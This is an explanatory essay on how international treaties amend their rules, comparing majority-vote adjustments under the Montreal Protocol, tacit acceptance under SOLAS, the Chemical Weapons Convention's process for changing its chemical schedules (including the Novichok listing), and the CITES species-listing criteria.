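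UNODA has scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, and the parties will then set the dates of the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027. Meyer wants that conference to put the decisions into effect at once, because the next opportunity might not come until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the process could implode without an agreement in December. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, has heard individual delegates wonder whether a different forum might work better, and he considers the 1925 Geneva Protocol an obvious choice.

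### Why the meaning moved and the enforcement did not

The treaty's member states have repeatedly agreed on what the ban covers, but under the same decision rule they have failed for more than thirty years to agree on how to check compliance. This is probably because agreeing on what the ban covers requires so little of them. A government that has given up biological weapons loses nothing by confirming that the ban includes synthetic ones. Inspections, however, would bring foreign officials into its laboratories and its companies' factories, and the benefit would depend on whether they found anything.

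The ban may be useful even without inspections. In his CBW Events reports, Guthrie points out that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. That is plausible, but armies may also have avoided these weapons because they are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the side that uses them. The ban did not restrain the Soviet Union, a powerful state that wanted the weapons and expected to keep its programme secret.

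The convention therefore answers part of the prematurity objection. Its drafters did not need to understand genetic engineering to ban its use for weapons, and their rule did not restrict medical research. But they could not settle in advance how to prove a violation, and the parties have not settled it since. A government that suspects a rival's biodefence laboratory has no more right under the convention to inspect it than it had in 1975.

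## Binding adjustments by majority vote: the Montreal Protocol

Parties to the Montreal Protocol can make a binding duty stricter by majority vote, and the new duty applies even to states that voted against it. Parties to the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention lack this power. The protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The main chemicals that governments set out to limit in 1987 were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams, and halons, used to put out fires. The protocol belongs to a 1985 framework convention that requires cooperation but no cuts in these chemicals. The protocol entered into force in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

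DeSombre (2000) points out in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that when states negotiated the protocol, chemists had shown in the laboratory that such compounds could destroy ozone, but nobody had yet observed the environmental damage. She calls the protocol the first global environmental treaty on a problem that was still only theoretical. It is therefore a good test of the reply to the prematurity objection, since states wrote a rule early and then had to correct it.

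### How an adjustment becomes binding

The protocol limits each party's production and consumption of listed chemicals to a percentage of what it produced or consumed in a base year. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports. An adjustment changes the percentages or the dates, and Article 2(9) sets out the procedure:

1. The parties assess the existing controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information from expert panels. Any adjustment must be based on such an assessment.
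2. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it.
3. At the meeting, the parties make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they may vote as a last resort. Adoption takes two thirds of the parties present and voting, plus a second condition that has changed over time.
5. The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, notifies all parties of the decision.
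6. Six months after the notice, the adjustment enters into force for every party, unless the decision sets another date.

States do not ratify adjustments and cannot opt out of them. A government that dislikes an adjustment can argue against it, vote against it or withdraw from the whole protocol. DeSombre finds it astonishing that scholars have written so little about this system, because international environmental law is usually made either by a commission whose rules states may refuse or by having every state ratify every change.

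The process is quick by the standards of treaty law. The parties adopted one set of adjustments at a meeting that ended on 17 September 1997. The depositary issued its notice, reproduced in *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), on 5 December, and the adjustments entered into force on 5 June 1998, less than nine months after the meeting.

### The second condition

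The original text of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, printed in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), required the two-thirds majority also to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This prevented small states from imposing cuts on the large industrial consumers by numbers alone. A large consumer that stayed away from the vote still counted in the total, so its absence helped to block the change. Developing countries used little of these chemicals, so they had little weight under this test.

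In 1990 the parties replaced the consumption test with a requirement, set out in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990), that the two thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. "Developing country" here means one that qualifies under Article 5, which originally covered those consuming less than 0.3 kilograms of the listed chemicals per person per year and gave them an extra ten years to comply.

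Suppose 150 developing countries and 40 developed countries vote. An adjustment then needs at least 127 of the 190 votes, including at least 76 from developing countries and 21 from developed countries. If 20 developed countries vote no, the adjustment fails even if all the other 170 parties support it. The double majority gives developing countries no extra protection in this example, because any proposal with 127 votes must already have at least 87 of theirs.

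The change to the voting rule was an amendment, so it bound only the states that ratified it. It entered into force on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the following July. The Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993) therefore prints the old and new voting conditions together. When the parties met in Copenhagen in November 1992, some were formally under the old voting rule and others under the new one. This is the same problem as the children's rights committee with two sizes, and it would have caused real trouble if the parties had needed to vote.

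### Why a new chemical needs an amendment

The parties can adjust controls only on chemicals already listed in the protocol's annexes. To list a new one, they must adopt an amendment, which then needs ratification. The 1987 text was less clear. Article 2(10) referred to the ordinary amendment procedure for adding or removing a substance, but also said that such a decision would take effect once two thirds of the parties present and voting accepted it. The London Amendment deleted the two-thirds provision. States were willing to let others vote on how fast they gave up a chemical they had already agreed to control, but not on whether they had to control a new one.

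The parties often adopt adjustments and amendments at the same meeting. At Copenhagen they adopted adjustments that bound every party from 22 September 1993, and an amendment adding methyl bromide and two other groups of chemicals, which needed 20 ratifications to take effect. They also adopted both in 1997. By September 1999, according to DeSombre, the protocol had 170 parties, of which 136 had joined the London Amendment, 99 the Copenhagen Amendment and only 24 the 1997 amendment. The parties have adopted decisions about ratification at most of their meetings since 1991.

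A state that has not accepted the amendment listing a chemical has no duty to control that chemical. An adjustment to the chemical's timetable is therefore presumably "binding on all parties" only in the sense that it binds all parties that have accepted the underlying control.

The 2016 Kigali Amendment shows the drawback of this boundary. Manufacturers adopted hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) as refrigerants because they do not harm the ozone layer, but many HFCs warm the climate hundreds or thousands of times as much as carbon dioxide does, weight for weight. The parties could not restrict HFCs by adjustment because the protocol did not list them. Micronesia and Mauritius proposed adding them in 2009. Governments adopted the amendment on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019, according to The Indian Express' *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). By November 2026, 176 of the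 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The other 22 include Iran, Iraq, Algeria and Kazakhstan.

Negotiation caused most of the delay before 2019. The parties took seven years to agree on the amendment, and they might have taken just as long to agree on an adjustment with the same content. Ratification added two more years, and states that have not ratified the amendment still have no duty to cut HFCs a decade after the parties agreed on it. Now that HFCs are on the list, the parties can use adjustments to speed up the reductions for states that have ratified.

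### From halving CFCs to banning them

The first CFC timetable was modest. For developed countries, the parties replaced it twice in five years:

| Adopted | Limits on the main CFCs, compared with 1986 |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Freeze from mid-1989, 20% cut from July 1993, 50% cut from July 1998 |
| 1990 | Full phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | 75% cut from January 1994, full phase-out from January 1996 |

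Under the 1987 text, a developed country that consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986, for example, could have consumed 80,000 tonnes a year until mid-1998 and 50,000 tonnes a year after that. (This example ignores the protocol's weighting of each chemical by how much ozone it destroys.) Its allowance for the ten years from January 1996 would have totalled 575,000 tonnes. The 1992 adjustment reduced that to zero, apart from any uses that the parties exempted.

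The parties adopted the 1996 ban in late November 1992, a little over seven months before the first cut, of 20%, was due under the original timetable. When they listed the solvent methyl chloroform in 1990, they promised to review in 1992 whether a faster phase-out was feasible, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* records that they adjusted the relevant article that year. Mostafa Tolba, who led the UN's environment programme during the negotiations, later described the protocol as a "start and strengthen" agreement, according to The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here*. Governments began with limited cuts, and experience with these gave them the confidence to accept more.

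Later adjustments dealt with issues the early ones had left open. Developed countries could still make some CFCs above their own limits to supply developing countries. In 1999 the parties agreed to cut this extra production in steps from 2003 and end it in 2010.

In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced many CFCs because they do less damage to ozone. Under the 1995 timetable, developing countries did not have to freeze their HCFC consumption until 2016 and could continue using the chemicals until 2040. The 2007 adjustment moved the phase-out date to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment installed by then. From 2030 to 2040, each country may use an annual average of 2.5% of its baseline, which is its average consumption for 2009 and 2010. In July 2025 delegates reviewed this allowance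 and kept it.

### The cut that would happen unless the parties stopped it

The original treaty made one of its cuts harder to cancel than to deepen. Under Article 2(4), the 50% reduction in CFCs would apply from July 1998 "unless the Parties decide otherwise". Cancelling it required the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, representing at least two thirds of the parties' consumption of CFCs. A further reduction under Article 2(9) also required a two-thirds vote, but the parties in favour had to represent only half of consumption.

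If 20 of 30 voting parties, with 60% of total consumption, wanted to cut CFCs further, they would win the vote. The same 20 could not cancel the 50% cut, because their share of consumption would be almost seven percentage points too low. Any group of parties with just over a third of consumption could therefore protect the 50% cut, but it would take more than half to block a stricter one.

The default mattered at least as much as the difference in votes. The parties had already agreed on future reductions, so the next cut would take effect on schedule even if a meeting deadlocked. Governments that wanted to keep making CFCs had to build a coalition to change the schedule, and manufacturers could not rely on deadlock to protect their market.

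The special rule protected only the 50% cut, not the freeze or the 20% cut. Article 2(9) refers to "adjustments and reductions" without requiring every adjustment to be a reduction. When the parties replaced the 50% cut with a full phase-out, the special rule disappeared too. The current text, reproduced in *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), uses the same vote for tightening and loosening. In theory, the majority that brought the CFC ban forward could also postpone it. But any party may go further than the protocol requires, so a majority that loosened the rules could not make stricter countries loosen theirs.

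### Exemptions for essential and critical uses

The parties can relax a ban without changing the timetable. The clause that bans CFCs from 1996 lets the parties permit any production or consumption needed for uses they agree are "essential". In 1992 they set up a process for judging applications, and DeSombre reports that they turned down a number of these. The applicant has to persuade the other parties, rather than exempting itself by sending in an objection.

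The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide, shows how such a clause can accompany a stricter rule. The parties listed it in 1992. In 1995 they agreed on a phase-out for developed countries, and two years later they brought it forward by five years. The figures below, from *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, give the consumption allowed as a share of 1991 levels:

| From January | 1995 timetable | 1997 timetable |
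|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 100% | 75% |
| 2001 | 75% | 50% |
| 2003 | 75% | 30% |
| 2005 | 50% | 0% |
| 2010 | 0% | 0% |

Both versions let the parties permit some use after the ban. The 1995 version limited this to "critical agricultural uses". The 1997 version set an earlier date for the ban but widened the wording of the exception to "critical uses". The clause has no upper limit or expiry date, so in principle the parties could have allowed a country more methyl bromide in 2005, when the ban began, than the 30% it could use in 2004. The strictness of the ban therefore depends on how many applications the parties approve each year as well as on its start date.

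A second exception, which needs no application, covers methyl bromide used for quarantine or to treat goods shortly before shipment. These uses do not count towards a country's consumption, so the phase-out does not apply to them. A 1999 amendment required countries to report the quantities used, but not to reduce them.

The London Amendment similarly changed the definition of production to exclude chemicals that factories use up entirely as raw material for other products. This weakened the treaty by the definition given earlier, because it narrowed what the rule covered. It may still have been sensible, because a chemical that is completely converted into something else cannot reach the ozone layer. But some of the chemical can escape before it is converted, and in November 2025 the parties were still discussing such uses and postponed a decision.

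Developed countries had to stop producing halons from 1994, apart from agreed exceptions, but aircraft still carry halon 1301 to suppress fires because there is no effective alternative. The protocol doesn't count recycled halon as new production, so airlines can draw on old stocks. In 2024 the parties adopted a decision meant to keep enough halon available.

Exemptions probably made the early bans easier to accept. A government that is unsure whether it can replace every use of a chemical will resist a fixed date if it cannot ask for more time. But an applicant with enough influence could get its exemption renewed for as long as it likes, and the Protocol relies on the other parties to refuse.

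### Whether the parties ever voted

The option of a majority vote is the most unusual part of the procedure, but it is not clear that the parties have ever used it. They adopted adjustments in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The texts of the 1995, 1997 and 1999 adjustments record that the meeting decided on the changes but give no vote tally. This is consistent with consensus, but a majority decision could be worded the same way.

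The protocol's record may therefore be evidence that the possibility of a vote helps, though not that outvoting reluctant states works. A lone objector under Article 2(9), unlike one at an NPT review conference, cannot block a proposal that the others are determined to adopt, so it does better to negotiate over dates and exceptions while the text is still open. Parties that only want to avoid embarrassment also have less reason to object. This is plausible, but the same consensus could have emerged without the voting rule if governments already wanted the changes.

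### Substitutes, trade and money

Governments probably did want the changes. Relatively few large chemical companies made CFCs, and some also developed the replacements. According to Jehn (2026), the major producers backed a phase-out only after finding substitutes, and the American manufacturer DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. A stricter timetable then meant a larger market for the new products. On this view, the parties could tighten the protocol so quickly because the companies with the most to lose had stopped resisting.

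Pielke (2012) goes further and argues that innovation came before the treaty. He concludes that new technology must first make international action on climate change possible, and that binding targets will not produce it. But Karen Litfin, a political scientist he quotes in support, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which there could be no substitutes without regulation, and many people also thought regulation was impossible without the promise of substitutes. Pielke relies on the second point.

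DeSombre's account supports the view that the prospect of substitutes made the first modest cuts acceptable, and that the cuts gave companies a reason to finish developing those substitutes. American companies had done some research, but no substitute was readily apparent when negotiations began, and any replacement was likely to be expensive. The United States had already restricted some uses of CFCs, which gave companies a reason to look for alternatives. Facing stricter laws at home, they preferred international rules that would also apply to their foreign competitors. An adjustment procedure suits this situation well because governments can set a cautious first target and move it once engineers have made progress, though it would have been much less useful if the engineers had failed to develop substitutes.

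Trade rules discouraged states from staying outside the protocol. Parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and the London Amendment banned exports to non-parties starting in 1993. A non-party could trade on the same terms as a member only if the parties found that it was complying with the controls. These rules also reinforce the lack of an opt-out, because a majority would have little power over a state that could withdraw to avoid an adjustment and keep trading as before.

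Developing countries needed a different incentive, since they had done little to cause the problem and had more urgent uses for their money. The London Amendment created the Multilateral Fund to pay their agreed extra costs of complying. It also allowed a developing country to notify the secretariat that it could not meet its obligations because the money or technology had not arrived. The other parties must then consider the case at their next meeting, and may not start non-compliance proceedings against the country in the meantime. A majority that imposes a faster phase-out on poorer countries therefore has to consider how it will be paid for.

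That bargain is under some strain. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years. Their technical panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica, so the fund will have roughly 41% to 57% of that.

Scientists can also independently check part of what countries report by measuring the gases in the atmosphere, which nobody can do for a hidden biological weapons programme. For HFC-23, the measurements imply emissions 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than the reported and estimated total. The parties do not know where the extra gas comes from.

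Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the controlled ozone-destroying substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. Substitutes, trade rules and money probably explain most of this, because they made governments willing to act. The adjustment procedure affected how soon their decisions bound everyone. If the parties had put the 1996 CFC ban into the Copenhagen Amendment instead of an adjustment, 71 of the 170 parties would still have had no duty under it in September 1999. Most of the large producers might well have ratified in time, so the damage to the ozone layer could have been small, but no manufacturer could have been sure that the ban would cover its competitors.

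## Changes that bind every state that does not object

Governments rarely accept a procedure like the Montreal Protocol's, under which the other parties can outvote and bind them. They agree more readily to tacit acceptance, which treats a government's silence as consent.

An objection can count towards a threshold that blocks the change for every state, or it can exempt only the state that objects. The main treaty on ship safety uses both kinds of objection.

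### Why the ship safety rules stopped changing

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for building, equipping and operating ships. Governments adopted the first version in 1914, after the Titanic sank, and the fourth in 1960. They adopted amendments to the 1960 version in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to *Conventions*, an overview by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for shipping.

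Early shipping treaties usually required two thirds of the parties to accept an amendment. IMO points out that this was normally more than the number of acceptances the treaty itself had needed to enter into force, especially once many states had joined. A government that failed to send in the paperwork held up an amendment just as much as one that opposed it.

Under the 1960 convention, as reproduced by the legal database i-law, a state could already opt out of an amendment by declaring in time that it did not accept it. This did not help, because the amendments never came into force and so no state needed an exemption. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that incorporated all six sets of amendments. It entered into force in May 1980, more than 13 years after governments had agreed on the first set.

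### How the 1974 convention reversed the burden

Article VIII of the new convention, which South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951* reprints in a schedule, kept the old procedure for the main articles and the first chapter of the annex. Two thirds of the parties must accept a change to these, and it binds only those that do. The rest of the annex contains the technical rules, and changing it works differently:

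1. Any party may propose a change, which IMO circulates at least six months before its Maritime Safety Committee considers it.
2. All parties may take part in the committee's decision. Adoption takes two thirds of those present and voting, and at least a third of all parties must be present.
3. The change counts as accepted after two years unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's gross tonnage. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but not one shorter than a year.
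4. Six months later the change enters into force for every party except those that have objected and not withdrawn the objection.

Suppose a treaty has 90 parties, and 50 of them accept an amendment, 35 never reply and 5 object. Under a rule requiring two thirds to accept, the amendment fails by 10 acceptances. Under the 1974 rule, it enters into force and binds the 85 parties that did not object. Defeating it would take 31 objections, or fewer if the objectors had half of the world's shipping tonnage.

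IMO says amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. Some take longer. According to i-law, a set adopted in May 2016 entered into force in January 2020. Governments have also added whole chapters to IMO's *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), 1974*, including one on ships in polar waters, in force since 2017, and one on ships carrying workers to offshore sites such as wind farms, in force since July 2024.

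Tacit acceptance speeds up a treaty change only after the change has been adopted. States also use it for the technical rules of MARPOL, IMO's convention on pollution from ships. In April 2025 they approved a draft change to these rules, the Net-Zero Framework, which would tighten emission standards for ship fuel and put a price on greenhouse gases. It would enter into force 16 months after adoption, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026). But governments voted in October 2025 to delay adoption by a year, and on 4 December 2026 they postponed it again. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) attributes the delay to differences with a handful of countries, although most countries supported the core design.

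Some delegations also disputed whether the fast procedure was available at all. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that several argued that a scheme with mandatory payments did not belong in the relevant MARPOL annex. If they are right, supporters would need a different and probably slower kind of treaty change. States accept silent approval more readily for rules about lifeboats than for charges that resemble a tax.

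### What an objection does under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no uses except as weapons or their ingredients, and is subject to the strictest controls. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals more widely used for peaceful purposes. An amendment to the convention's main text fails if a single state votes against it, but *Article XV* sets out an easier procedure for the schedules. Paragraph 4 applies this procedure to every change to the schedules, and to changes elsewhere in the annexes that are only administrative or technical. It excludes some provisions, such as the definitions relating to challenge inspections, which one state can demand of another.

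Paragraph 5 sets out the steps:

1. Any party sends a proposal to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the agency that carries out the convention. The Director-General circulates it and has 60 days to evaluate its consequences.
2. The Executive Council, made up of 41 member governments, has 90 days to recommend that the parties adopt or reject the proposal.
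3. If no party objects within 90 days of receiving the recommendation, it becomes final. This applies to a recommendation to reject as well.
4. If even one party objects, the Conference of all parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, but under Article VIII of the convention it can decide by a two-thirds vote if that fails.
5. An approved change enters into force for all parties 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or the Conference sets another period.

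A single objection therefore prevents approval by silence, but it does not defeat the change or exempt the state that objected. A two-thirds majority can then add a new chemical to the list for all parties without ratification. The parties to the Montreal Protocol cannot add chemicals by adjustment. States could accept this more easily because the convention already banned every toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it was listed.

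### From Salisbury to a longer list

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. On 30 June the same chemical, in a discarded perfume bottle, poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The agent belonged to the Novichok group, which Soviet chemists had developed during the Cold War, and was not on any schedule. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) explain in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about these agents by the 1990s but did not try to include them in the convention, because this could have exposed their intelligence sources and drawn other countries' attention to a new class of weapon.

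In April 2018 Guatemala raised the possibility of changing the schedules, and Russia itself suggested that OPCW staff draft a change. According to Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, the countries asking for this did not fully appreciate that a member state had to make the formal request. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands made one on 16 October, proposing two large families of Novichok agents. The Council recommended their proposal by consensus on 14 January 2019. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not oppose it.

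Russia had submitted a rival package of five items on 29 November 2018. One item covered carbamates, a different class of nerve agents that the United States had researched during the Cold War but never made into weapons. The Council rejected the package on 25 February 2019, largely because OPCW staff had concluded that another item did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. On 9 April, shortly before the 90-day deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals went to the Conference.

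Russia wanted to merge the two proposals, but the Western sponsors refused. OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) records that Russia dropped the disputed item in September after consulting the sponsors. The Conference adopted both proposals together by consensus on 27 November 2019. The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the changes entered into force for all of them on 7 June 2020. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) confirms that no state had to ratify the changes.

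These were the first changes to the schedules since the convention entered into force in 1997, and the Western proposal took effect almost 20 months after it was submitted. If nobody had objected, the Council's recommendation would have become final in mid-April 2019 and the change could have taken effect around October, so Russia's objection delayed it by roughly eight months. The objection probably also helped Russia get the carbamates listed, because the Western sponsors had a reason to seek consensus even if they could have won a vote.

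### What listing the agents changed

The Salisbury attack was already illegal under the convention, which, like the Biological Weapons Convention, uses a purpose-based ban. The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors can routinely check. They "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to their introduction, reprinted in OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

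A defence laboratory that made Novichok agents to test gas masks, for example, had no duty to report them as Schedule 1 chemicals before June 2020. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), a state had until 2 October 2020 to declare any undeclared facility that was already working on the new chemicals and planned to continue in 2021. The state then had to accept an initial inspection and agree on arrangements for later ones. States also had to file yearly reports on the work and notify OPCW of any transfer to another country. Costanzi and Koblentz note an exception for laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes.

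The new duties did not apply retroactively. Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute at Shikhany where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichok agents originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if Russia finished the demolition before June 2020, it would never have to declare the site.

The list was also out of date within months. In April 2020 Costanzi and Koblentz urged states to add more Novichok families, because one of the new entries covered only a single chemical and a weapon maker could produce a close variant. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on any schedule. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several chemicals that states had just added. Using it as a weapon was still illegal, but the new declaration rules did not cover a laboratory making it.

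### What an opt-out costs

An opt-out makes a change easier to adopt because no government has to fear being bound against its will. States can also opt out of species listings and whaling limits. But the state with the strongest reason to opt out may be the one whose conduct prompted the change. If the Chemical Weapons Convention had allowed opt-outs, Russia could have used its objection in April 2019 to avoid declaring its work on Novichok agents, while every other party would have had to declare theirs. Soviet chemists had invented the agents in Russia, and Britain had accused Russia of using them.

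Supporters of opt-outs can reply that it is better for a state to object openly than to block the rule for everyone. Under SOLAS, a government has to object in writing, and IMO informs all the others, so they all know which state is outside the rule. The government can also withdraw its objection later without a new negotiation.

Objecting can also cause problems for a state's ships abroad. Ships carry certificates showing that they meet SOLAS standards, and foreign ports normally accept them. But parties that have accepted an amendment don't have to recognise an objector's certificates on the matters the amendment covers. A government that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, or longer if the committee agrees, and its certificates remain valid abroad.

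This reply is convincing for ships. A better lifeboat protects the people on board even if another country's ships lack one, and an objector's ships still have to enter foreign ports. It is less convincing for weapons, because most of the danger may come from the one state that objected, and a secret laboratory, unlike a ship, never has to enter a foreign port. A rule binding the other 192 members could still stop the weapon from spreading further, but it would do little about the threat that prompted it.

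Opt-outs can also multiply. If a safety rule is expensive, each government that objects gives its shipowners an advantage, and other governments may object to protect theirs. SOLAS limits this because a change fails for everyone once more than a third of the parties have objected.

### Who can start, block or loosen a rule

The table compares the two procedures on the four questions, and its last row adds what a lone objector can do.

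| | SOLAS technical rules | Chemical weapons schedules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may start a change? | Any party | Any party |
| What vote does it need? | Two thirds in committee, then too few objections to block it | A Council recommendation and no objections, or else a decision by the Conference, by two thirds if consensus fails |
| Do tightening and loosening need the same vote? | Yes | Yes |
| What stays in force if nobody agrees? | The old rule | The old schedules, and the ban on all chemical weapons |
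| What can one objector do? | Exempt itself | Send the change to the Conference |

Neither procedure treats loosening a rule differently from tightening it, so states that stay silent can be bound by a weaker rule as easily as by a stricter one. Suppose two thirds of the governments in IMO's committee vote to relax a fire safety standard. A country that disagrees can opt out and keep the old standard for its own ships, but it cannot hold other countries to that standard. Those countries then have cheaper ships and a lower legal standard.

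Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if the Council recommended removing a nerve agent from Schedule 1, any party could object within 90 days and force the Conference to decide. Opponents would then need just over a third of the votes to keep the agent listed. If they lost, the removal would bind them too, but using the agent as a weapon would still be illegal.

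## Listing criteria and cautious removal: the CITES endangered species convention

Governments that have joined CITES, the 1973 *Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species of Wild Fauna and Flora*, need the same vote to loosen a rule as to tighten it, but they have agreed to require more evidence before relaxing protection. The convention has 185 parties and covers more than 40,900 species, most of them plants (Harris, Botchwey and colleagues, *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the CITES Conference of the Parties*, 2025). CITES controls only international trade, so it has no direct effect on disease, habitat loss or hunting for local markets.

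### The appendices and the vote to change them

Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction that trade affects or may affect. Moving a specimen across a border requires both an export permit and an import permit, and the importing country must be satisfied that the buyer will not use it primarily for commercial purposes. For wild animals and plants, this amounts to a ban on commercial trade.

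Appendix II covers species that could become threatened with extinction if states did not regulate trade in them. It also includes species that customs officers could easily confuse with listed ones. Commercial trade in these species is legal, but the exporting country may issue a permit only if its scientific authority has advised that the export will not harm the species' survival. Moving a species from Appendix I to Appendix II is called downlisting.

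Under Article XV, any party may propose a change to either appendix at least 150 days before a conference. The parties meet every two to three years. A change passes if two thirds of those voting yes or no support it, and it enters into force 90 days after the meeting, without ratification. In 2016, for example, the parties agreed to list all eight pangolin species in Appendix I, and CITES's *Implications of the transfer of a species to Appendix I* (2019) records that the listing took effect on 2 January 2017. An amendment to the convention's main text needs acceptance by two thirds of the parties and binds only those that accept it.

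A single vote can decide whether a species is listed. At the conference in Samarkand, Uzbekistan, in December 2025, the parties voted by 79 to 39, with 15 abstentions, to list guggul, a shrub harvested for its resin, in Appendix II. With 118 votes cast, 79 was the minimum needed to pass.

A party that dislikes a change has the same 90 days to enter a reservation. The others then treat it as a non-party for trade in that species. This opt-out, like the one for ship safety rules, mainly helps states that want to keep trading. A different article lets any party adopt stricter measures at home, so a state that tried and failed to keep a species in Appendix I can still refuse imports of it, but it cannot stop other countries from trading.

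The parties can also change the appendices by post between conferences. If no party objects to a proposal within 30 days of the secretariat's final recommendations, it takes effect 90 days later. If any party objects, the proposal goes to a postal vote, and if fewer than half of the parties take part, it goes to the next conference.

### From the Berne criteria to the 1994 resolution

The convention does not define "threatened with extinction". At their first conference, in Berne in 1976, the parties adopted criteria that required more evidence to remove a species than to add one. This was reasonable because extinction is permanent, whereas an unnecessary listing costs traders money. But a species could enter Appendix I on little evidence and then stay there because nobody had paid for the surveys that would show it was safe. Exporting states objected to this.

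The listing of the African elephant supported their case. The parties moved the species to Appendix I in 1989 and recognised in a later resolution that populations in certain countries may not have met the Berne criteria at the time.

The parties began to revise the criteria in 1992. CITES's *New criteria for amendment of Appendices I and II* describes how they brought in the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which also publishes the Red List, the standard assessment of which species are at risk. Technical experts met in London that November and prepared a first draft. In 1994 the parties adopted the result as Resolution Conf. 9.24, declaring in its preamble that the Berne criteria had not been an adequate basis for decisions.

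The new resolution still favored caution, but the parties kept arguing about how strongly. Under the 1994 text, they were to act "in the best interest of the conservation of the species" whenever they were uncertain. In comments CITES collected during a later review, South Africa proposed adding that measures should be proportionate to the anticipated risk. The Species Survival Network (SSN), a coalition of conservation groups, preferred the original wording because reviewers had so often complained that data were missing or hard to collect. The 2013 revision, *Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP16)*, contains both ideas.

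Some exporting states are still dissatisfied with the listing criteria. In CITES's *Proposed amendments to Resolution Conf. 9.24 (Rev. CoP17)* (2022), Botswana, Cambodia, Eswatini, Namibia and Zimbabwe argued that the criteria ignore people who depend on wildlife for income and food. They said an Appendix I listing can take away these people's legal income while poaching, pollution and climate change continue to reduce the species. They wanted to allow new listings only where international trade is "the key driver" of a decline. The secretariat advised against adopting the changes without more study. In 2025 the parties also declined to adopt a document on human rights, livelihoods and food security, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 4 December 2025* (2025).

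The five governments are right that a trade ban does little for a species if trade is not what threatens it. But their test would also exclude species that face several threats, of which trade is not the largest but is the one governments can stop most quickly.

### The biological criteria and their numbers

To qualify for Appendix I, a species that trade does or may affect must also meet at least one of three biological criteria:

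- **A small wild population**, together with a further weakness, such as a continuing decline or the concentration of most animals in one place.
- **A restricted area of distribution**, again with a further weakness, such as fragmentation.
- **A marked decline** in the wild population, which the parties can observe directly or infer from evidence such as shrinking habitat.

The resolution gives numerical guidelines for some of these terms:

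| Term | Guideline |
|---|---|
| Small wild population | Fewer than 5,000 individuals |
| Very small subpopulation | Fewer than 500 individuals |
| Marked long-term decline | A fall to between 5% and 30% of the original level |
| Marked long-term decline, commercially fished species | Usually a fall to between 5% and 20% |
| Marked recent decline | 50% or more in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer |
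| Marked recent decline in a small population | 20% or more in five years or two generations, whichever is longer |

Suppose a slow-breeding antelope once numbered 100,000 and now numbers 20,000. Its population is well above the guideline for a small population, but it could still qualify for Appendix I because it has fallen to 20% of its original level. A fast-breeding species with the same figures might not qualify, because it could recover sooner.

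A species qualifies for Appendix II if it would probably meet the criteria for Appendix I in the near future without regulation of trade. The resolution defines "near future" as more than five years and less than ten.

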